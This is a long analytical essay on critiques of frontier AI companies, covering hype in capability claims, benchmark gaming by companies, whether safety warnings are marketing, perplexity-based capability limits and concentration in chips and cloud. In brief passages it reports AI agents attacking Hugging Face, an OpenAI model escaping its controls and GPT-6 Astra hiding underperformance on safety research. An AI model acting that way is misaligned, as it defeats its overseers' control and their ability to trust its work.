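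Gyges is clearly right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who works for a public body that can penalise the bank. The Hugging Face investigation shows how a company can set the limits of an inquiry. The three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, and their remit did not include the earlier warnings or OpenAI's own response, which reflect worst on its management.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), an essay written in a personal capacity, Cotra thinks the companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify. Her remedy is for evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible, which would also let readers judge the evaluators. The Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, since it describes its methods and quotes many of the agents' messages. METR's November assessment of Anthropic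 fell well short of it because of the redactions.

For now, critics have to choose between the Future of Life Institute, which is largely independent of the companies but relies mostly on public information, and METR, which sees much more but on terms the companies agree to. A finding deserves more confidence when both reach it, as they do on how poorly the companies can rule out a loss of control.

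### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies without their permission. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026).

International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the FTC sent both companies formal demands for evidence on 14 October. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers records of security failures, privacy practices and safeguards, as well as marketing material and internal documents about how the company describes its products' abilities and risks. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify. The FTC can issue such demands before deciding whether to bring a case, so they do not show that either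 company broke the law.

With both sets of documents, the FTC could compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew at the time. Neither the institute nor METR can force a company to hand over that evidence. The attack on Hugging Face may be hard to turn into a consumer case because the agents harmed another business and OpenAI says its own customers lost nothing. The FTC would probably need to find a specific safety promise that misled customers.

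## Do the companies exaggerate what their systems can do?

The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic cover how each company describes what its products can do. Critics often dismiss these descriptions as hype. Hype here means a claim that is stronger than the evidence for it at the time. Whether a claim is hype therefore doesn't depend on whether it comes true, just as someone who is certain that a coin will land heads is overconfident even if it does.

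Frontier companies have exaggerated in several documented cases, mostly about how soon their systems would do something or how much they were already doing. But many people who expected less were further from the truth than the companies.

### Who writes Anthropic's code?

In March 2025, Amodei made a forecast specific enough to check. He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He did not say whose code he meant. The most charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic's own code, because programmers there had early access to its tools.

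The deadline passed in September 2025. The following month, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that within Anthropic the prediction was "absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all its code, Amodei answered "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared codebase.

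Other people at Anthropic also gave high figures. In January 2026 the engineer Boris Cherny put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave a measured figure of just over 80% for May. The company's share prospectus reported more than 90% for September, according to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

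| Date | Who gave the figure | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic, looking back | Low single digits (merged code) |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% (merged code) |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "Pretty much 100%" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% (merged code) |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus | Over 90% ("contributions") |

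Anthropic therefore reached 90% about a year after Amodei's deadline, or a few months sooner if it passed that level during the summer. The forecast was hype when he made it, since the share had been in the low single digits weeks earlier. It was also useful, because it had a number and a date, and the change he described later happened at his company.

Amodei's "Absolutely true" is harder to defend, because he was describing his own company and could have looked up the figure. Redwood Research accepts that someone who read the whole exchange carefully could get roughly the right idea. But journalists repeated the first answer, and Amodei did not clearly correct it.

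People disagree partly because they count different things. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% in the spring if they included scripts and experimental code. That may be what Cherny had in mind. According to Montoro, the prospectus does not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. It also warns that nobody outside the company has verified several of its operating figures.

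The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to how much more work gets done. Suppose a programmer who writes 100 lines a day has an AI system add 900 lines of routine checks. AI now writes 90% of her code, but she still writes 100 lines, and the checks may be worth very little. In 2025 Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really did write 90% of Anthropic's code, it would make the company's engineers less than twice as productive.

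Anthropic has acknowledged this problem. It reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The prospectus gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. Engineers can hardly have become five times as productive in three months. The later figure is an average rather than the output of a typical engineer, so a few people running many agents could raise it a great deal. For an investor, it is a measure of how much code Anthropic produces and provides little evidence of what the code is worth.

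### Ten Erdős problems and 722 manuscripts

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced in a since-deleted social media post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025). He lists a problem as open if he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published.

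Weil could have truthfully said that GPT-5 was good at finding forgotten papers, which is useful. Instead, he claimed a discovery without asking the person who kept the list. This is one of the clearest cases of hype by a frontier company because the claim was false when he made it and a single email could have prevented it.

Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which really had been open. Weil's post was wrong about GPT-5, but its general idea, that OpenAI's models could settle Erdős problems, soon proved right.

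On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them (about 0.4%) the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Critics should want companies to correct mistakes this quickly. In November, the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checkable proofs, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code of this kind.

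The number 722 could still mislead someone who took it for the number of problems solved. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 problems, and Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000:

372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9%

A mathematician who gave the model a similar problem could therefore expect it to make progress about one time in eleven. That is remarkable for open problems, most of which the model attempted from a single prompt, but the model is far from able to solve whatever it is given. Announcements of this kind should always include the number of attempts.

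### Whose forecasts were best?

Individual cases can't show whether company leaders' predictions are further off than other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

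| Forecast | What happened, according to Todd |
|---|---|
| Median AI researcher, December 2024: AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
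| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI completes tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability | April 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: frontier companies reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |

Todd admits he was wrong to give AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the one in the first row by December 2027. He also thinks many people misread low scores. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a very low score may be only a few doublings from a high one.

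A year's delay matters a great deal to anyone who acts on a forecast, even if a forecaster might consider it small. An employer that stopped hiring programmers in the spring of 2025 because of Amodei's prediction would have been short of staff for the following year. The results also depend on which forecasts Todd scored. Most concern test scores and revenue, which both rose very fast. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now. A sceptic who predicted that daily economic life would barely change has a better record than one who predicted that the models would stop improving.

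*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred but was still more accurate than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. At those rates, something the scenario placed a year ahead would take 16 to 18 months.

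Some company leaders did much worse than Todd's average suggests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. It also marks as missed Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce that year, although Altman had written only that they "may". Only one of the five forecasts it has settled came true. However, the site has no named author. It also sets out to collect the "loudest" predictions, so its list probably contains more failures than a random sample would.

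### How test scores mislead

Companies usually announce a model with its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A score can be accurate and still give a false impression if the company chose it from many.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

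This would raise the published score even if all 27 versions were equally good. If luck typically moves a score by about 10 points in either direction (a standard deviation of 10), the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so some of the winner's lead is real, but readers can't tell how much unless the company reports how many versions it tried.

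A company can also tune a model to a leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, partly because the site showed closed models to voters more often than open ones. Training on more of this data could more than double a model's score on a test built from similar questions. The resulting model is good at winning votes on Chatbot Arena, which may not help someone who wants it to check a contract.

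Meta did publish a result for one model and release another. Its high-ranking entry in April 2025 was a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, and TechCrunch reported that month that the version developers could download ranked far lower. Meta labelled the entry as experimental, but developers who chose Llama 4 for its rank got a different model.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from these findings that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, not how well a model does long and important work. This is a fair criticism of a popularity vote, since voters rarely check the facts, but it does not apply to tests with verifiable answers.

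Those tests have a different weakness. If the questions and answers are on the internet, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model can then repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty:

sign of memorising = score on the published questions − score on the new questions

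*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on new questions modelled on a popular test of school arithmetic. Several models did noticeably worse on the new questions, but the leading companies' models showed little sign of having memorised the original ones. Leaked questions were therefore a real problem, but they did not explain the best scores on that test.

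FrontierMath raised a similar suspicion. OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of its problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only after the company announced a record score in December 2024. OpenAI should have disclosed its role along with the score. But memorising can't explain the later results in mathematics, because those problems had no known solutions.

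### Can they do paid work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to ordinary employment, in which a model is given a whole job and judged on whether the client would accept the result. The test uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Most were jobs that professionals had already done for clients. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

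An AI agent gets the same written brief and files as the professional did. Trained human judges then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The main score is the automation rate:

automation rate = projects where the agent's work is at least as good ÷ all projects

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5%, or about 6, of the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private so that developers cannot train on them. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting, which would be about 95 projects. Anthropic's table lists about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

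The early result was good evidence against claims in 2025 that agents could already replace remote workers. But critics who still cite it are using a figure that is now wrong by a factor of more than 16.

A score of 41.3% does not mean that agents can do 41.3% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to people, as well as types of work that take a long time to evaluate. They also counted every project equally, though half cost $200 or less and the average was $633. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would score 50% but earn at most about a sixth of the money. An agent that fails more than half the time also needs someone to find its failures, which takes up some of the time it saves.

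People who use AI at work can misjudge how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

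The trial tested early 2025 tools on programmers who already knew their code extremely well, and both conditions probably made AI less helpful. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR also found that the experiment had become hard to run, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. It concluded that the real benefit was probably larger than these estimates.

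The first trial is therefore out of date as evidence that AI slows programmers down, but it is still a good reason to distrust their impressions of how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower and, according to The Decoder, cites METR's research on how programmers overrate their gains. A critic should give more weight to timed work than to a poll, even when the poll shows that staff find AI useless.

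### A $20 billion difference in revenue

Exaggerated revenue can cost investors money even if every claim about the software is true. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. In October, Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* put it at $50 billion. Sources said the higher figure had been adjusted upwards to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

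If a business pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and OpenAI receives $20 of it, OpenAI could count either amount as revenue. Accountants accept both methods in different circumstances, but an investor who compares one company's $100 with another's $20 will reach the wrong conclusion. The difference also makes some of Todd's comparisons rough, because they combine revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic.

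Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it assumes that one month represents a year. OpenAI's actual sales in the third quarter were about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, while the company described its revenue as "rapidly growing". Both can be true, since the flat figure covers only the autumn and OpenAI may have been describing the whole year.

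The $70 billion figure was misleading, but a critic who accuses OpenAI of inflating it would have to show that the company supplied the number and hid how it was calculated. OpenAI and Anthropic could prevent the confusion by publishing revenue calculated both ways.

### When the charge of hype was wrong

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that AI has since made in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem fourteen months later, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Marcus had good reason to ask for evidence in 2025, but when he ruled the forecast out, he also claimed more than his evidence supported.

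The documented exaggerations are specific, and none is evidence that AI systems weren't improving quickly. Amodei predicted a date about a year too early, Weil announced discoveries that other people had made, and Meta advertised a rank that its released model had not earned. Critics who called AI progress mostly hype were wrong about mathematics and programming, and rising scores on the Remote Labor Index also count against them.

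Companies will make fewer checkable forecasts if critics criticize every wrong one and ignore vague promises. Redwood Research worried that its own criticism of Amodei might have this effect, and asked for more short-term predictions with clear tests. It was more troubled by his reluctance to admit a mistake than by the mistake itself.

In the same March 2025 conversation, Amodei made a larger prediction, with a confidence of "maybe 70 or 80 percent". He said that within two to four years, models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. The earliest of those dates is March 2027, and a model that completes 41.3% of freelance projects is still far from that level.

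## Are the companies' warnings of danger a sales pitch?

The leaders of frontier AI companies say their technology could cause a catastrophe, and critics suspect they say so for commercial reasons. The companies can gain from such warnings, but a company can profit from a true warning as well as a false one. A burglar-alarm company benefits from warning customers about burglars, and whether the warning is accurate depends on how many burglaries there are.

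Critics make the accusation in several forms:

- **Advertising.** A product that could endanger humanity must be very powerful, so the warning attracts customers and investors.
- **Regulatory capture.** Frightened lawmakers may pass rules that large companies can live with and small ones can't.
- **Distraction.** People who are discussing extinction pay less attention to the harm that AI does now.

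### September 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Amodei.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since around the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face and feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted every frontier company to let in outside evaluators, and companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked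 progress. He also wanted governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

*Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. According to Olson, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all endorsed a potential pause that weekend, and global markets dipped the following Monday. "Pause" is stronger than what Amodei proposed. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

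The timing made people suspicious. Anthropic was about to file for its share offering, possibly that same week, and hoped to raise $100 billion. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) had already reported in late August that the watchdog group Public Citizen accused the companies of hypocrisy for warning of cyberattacks after blocking regulation.

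### Do the warnings advertise the product?

Earlier in 2026 Altman himself accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Anthropic had unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release, and Amodei had repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis". By September Altman agreed with Amodei about slowing down. The attack on Hugging Face in July gave him a good reason to change his mind, but he was still judging a competitor when he made the earlier remark.

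Bender and Hanna argue more broadly in *The AI Con* that "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to solve humanity's problems, are alike because both treat the software as enormously powerful. Quartz similarly read an earlier essay by Amodei as partly "a positioning statement".

Warnings can work as advertising and still be accurate. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview implied that the model was unusually good at hacking, which flattered Anthropic. A few months later the model and one researcher found the attack on HAWK, so the ability was real. Critics can test such a warning by checking whether the model can do what the company warns about.

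It is also unclear whether warnings of danger help companies sell AI. Axios cites a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and reports that opponents blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. These opponents may have been more worried about electricity bills than human extinction. But in Hou and colleagues' experiment, warnings of catastrophe made people think worse of AI.

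Investors may react differently from the public. Markets fell after the September statements, but Anthropic's shares rose about 7% in November when it announced a six-week delay to its next model. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have thought that a company able to wait must be comfortably ahead. If caution raises a company's value, its leaders have a financial reason to advertise it, and the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice.

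Some of the warnings predate the products. Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, several years before he co-founded Anthropic. Neither man can have invented the danger to sell ChatGPT or Claude, though both may have timed later warnings to help sales.

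The companies' warnings have sometimes come with real sacrifices, too. OpenAI says that its September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost", although one of its models had just escaped its controls, which gave it an urgent reason to stop anyway. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

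### Do they shut out competitors?

Safety rules can favour large companies because many of the costs are the same whatever a company's size. Suppose every developer must pay $10 million for an audit. That is 0.02% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million.

Lawmakers can avoid this problem by exempting small developers, as California did in SB 53. OpenAI's leaders asked for a similar exemption in 2023, when they wrote that the world should not apply the same standards to technology "far below this bar", meaning far less powerful than superintelligence (quoted in The Decoder). We would not expect a company that wanted to burden every start-up with paperwork to ask for this.

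Sacks, the White House adviser, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley worry instead that a slowdown would keep the leading companies ahead. That depends on the rule. If every company must wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next, a company that is six months ahead stays ahead. If no company may go beyond a certain level of capability until safeguards improve, the leader has to stop at that level and its rivals can catch up. Amodei has proposed waiting periods, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed capability limits.

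*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the most detailed case against Amodei. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic will revise them if they get in its way. For example, Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause makes the prediction about revisions more believable.

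A rule can suit the company that proposes it and still be a good one. Health inspections favor a clean restaurant over a dirty one, and they also benefit diners. But the restaurant should not write the inspectors' checklist, and Karpf's better point is that the same applies to AI companies. He thinks embedded evaluators would either earn industry salaries from people invested in Anthropic or earn much less and eventually apply for jobs there. He also shares Gyges's objection that they lack a bank supervisor's authority.

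Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In the same September essay, Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators. In November he proposed legislation, and wrote that a federal law should mostly leave states free to pass stricter laws and should not protect companies that comply with it from being sued for carelessness. A company seeking capture would probably want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", strongly agrees with Amodei on both.

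The accusers also have interests. Sacks and Gurley are venture capitalists, and investors in smaller AI companies could gain from fewer rules. If a motive were enough to dismiss Amodei's argument, it would be enough to dismiss theirs.

Public Citizen's charge doesn't fit easily with the charge of capture, since one says that the companies block regulation and the other that they want it. Both could be true if companies fight strict rules and support mild ones, so critics should name the bill. The charge of hypocrisy is also most serious if the warnings are true, because the companies would then have blocked protection against a real danger. (Lobbying, campaign money and the antitrust suit over the slowdown belong under "Do a few companies hold too much power?")

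### Do they distract from present harm?

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today, such as military AI, which she said is already used "to kill people". She thinks Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, war or the environmental effects of data centres.

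OpenAI's 2023 request supports the concern about distraction, even though it counts against the charge of capture. If governments reserve strict oversight for superintelligence, the chatbots and screening programs people use today may not receive it. Amodei's September essay is a weaker example, because one of his two main reasons for slowing down was a break-in that had already happened.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias.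 People were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

This is good evidence against the claim that a warning of extinction makes readers stop caring about discrimination, but it doesn't fully answer Shoker. Someone filling in a survey can worry about both, while a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence has one day less for military AI. Researchers could test whether the companies' warnings reduced attention to present harms by counting hearings, news stories and research grants on those harms before and after the warnings.

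### Do people with nothing to sell agree?

Some researchers outside the companies also warn of danger, while others disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, argued in a public debate that year that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against him. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also reject the idea of a sudden superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did.

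These researchers have some interests of their own, since they raise grants and sell books. But their disagreement makes it hard either to call the warnings a marketing invention or to treat them as settled science.

Some parts of the warnings are easier to check than others. METR's November assessment supports Amodei's claim that progress at Anthropic has sped up, although readers cannot see most of the evidence. Amodei gave a date for his fear about a swarm taking over the internet, so people will know by September 2027 whether agents became that capable. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in the same way, and critics may reasonably ask companies that make one to explain how they reached it.

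### The proposals to limit capability

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the limits should change over time and that a company should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

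They suggest measuring progress with perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week or so earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and researchers look at the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

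Companies cut text into tokens differently, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one-quarter. The first treats the word as a single token, so its loss per token is 1.39. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one-half, so its loss per token is 0.69, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A simple limit on perplexity per token would therefore restrain OpenAI's rival first. Pachocki did suggest combining perplexity with other measurements. Companies could also largely fix this problem by calculating the loss per character on the same text.

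On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Loss is measured before that stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit and keep making its model more powerful. More reinforcement learning could even make models less safe, since GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance on safety research grew during that stage.

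The proposal's more basic weakness is that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that didn't, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first proposal, and both companies released data that they normally keep private. But a promise to respect an unspecified limit doesn't require a company to give up anything. OpenAI could show it is serious by naming a numerical limit that its next model might reach.

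### What would show that a company is insincere?

Critics could look for these kinds of evidence:

- **Private opposition.** The company lobbies against a rule that it supports in public.
- **Private disbelief.** Its leaders tell each other that the danger they describe to lawmakers is negligible.
- **Different stories.** It tells regulators that a model is dangerous and customers that the same model is safe for the same use.
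- **Special treatment.** It asks for an exemption from a precaution that it recommends for everyone else.

In 2023 TIME reported an example close to the first. While Altman was calling for regulation around the world, OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted lighter rules than its public statements suggested, but weaker evidence that Altman didn't believe his warnings, because he could fear future systems and still think the rules for GPT-3 too strict. The internal documents the FTC has demanded from OpenAI and Anthropic could be more revealing.

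A company's sincerity also doesn't show how much it will give up for safety. Gavin Baker, the investor who doesn't want a few people to control intelligence, thinks Amodei was surely sincere in September but that the proposals would be good for Amodei's business. Karpf objects that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Delaying the listing would not in itself have made Claude safer, and a listed company has to disclose more. However, Anthropic now has shareholders who expect it to grow, which could make it harder for the company to choose a long pause.

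## Do a few companies hold too much power?

The charge of excessive power is strongest for the chips and data centres that frontier AI depends on, because a handful of companies control them. It is weaker for the models, because several companies sell similar ones and the price of a given level of ability has been falling fast. Among frontier AI companies, the charge applies most to Google, which designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and runs some of the world's most popular software.

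Market power is a company's ability to raise prices, lower quality or shut out rivals without losing many customers. It differs from size, since the only bakery on an island has market power, while a huge airline may have very little on a route that five others fly. It also differs from political influence, since a company with many competitors can still lobby, and a monopolist can be unpopular with politicians.

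The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in technology, connects market power with political influence in *Artificial Power* (2025). It argues that AI mainly strengthens the few companies that already have the most data, computers and money, and that people should ask whether OpenAI's power is good for society instead of whether ChatGPT is useful. The institute calls "AI" a "strategic marketing term", but its argument passes the replacement test, because a few companies' control over AI would be just as worrying if "AI" were replaced with "this software".

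### Who controls each layer?

| Layer | Leading companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | Nearly all leading AI chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 66% of AI computing capacity in use, end of 2025 |
| Data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Over 70% of AI computing capacity |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 67% of business spending, second quarter of 2026 |
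| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI | Nearly level in users' votes, March 2026 |
| Applications | Depends on the product | No single market |

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the chip supply depends on a chain of companies. Nvidia, Google and others design the chips. Three companies make most of the special memory. TSMC makes the chips, mainly in Taiwan, and joins the parts together. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the finest patterns. If any of these companies cannot expand, the others cannot deliver many more chips.

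Competition officials often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Nvidia's 66% share would contribute 4,356 by itself. This is a rough guide, because the 66% is a share of the computing capacity in use, not of this year's sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also warns that its estimates are imprecise, though it reports the most confidence in those for Nvidia. But Nvidia's contribution alone would exceed 1,800 unless its share were below about 42%.

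Nvidia's profits also suggest market power. In its financial year to January 2026, it kept about 71 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct costs of its products. Some of that pays for research, but a company with strong competitors would struggle to charge so much above cost.

Google is becoming a more serious rival. For years it has rented its chips to other companies through its cloud service, and in 2026 it also began selling them to customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that shipments reached about 800,000 chips in the third quarter and had twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

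Data centres are less concentrated than chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, while all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, and Google also sells a rival to Claude.

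The cloud companies also rent computers to other businesses, and *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) gives their combined share as 67%. They compete with each other. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that, in the year to the third quarter, Amazon's share fell by three percentage points, Google's rose by three, and Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. But a British inquiry found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched supplier each year.

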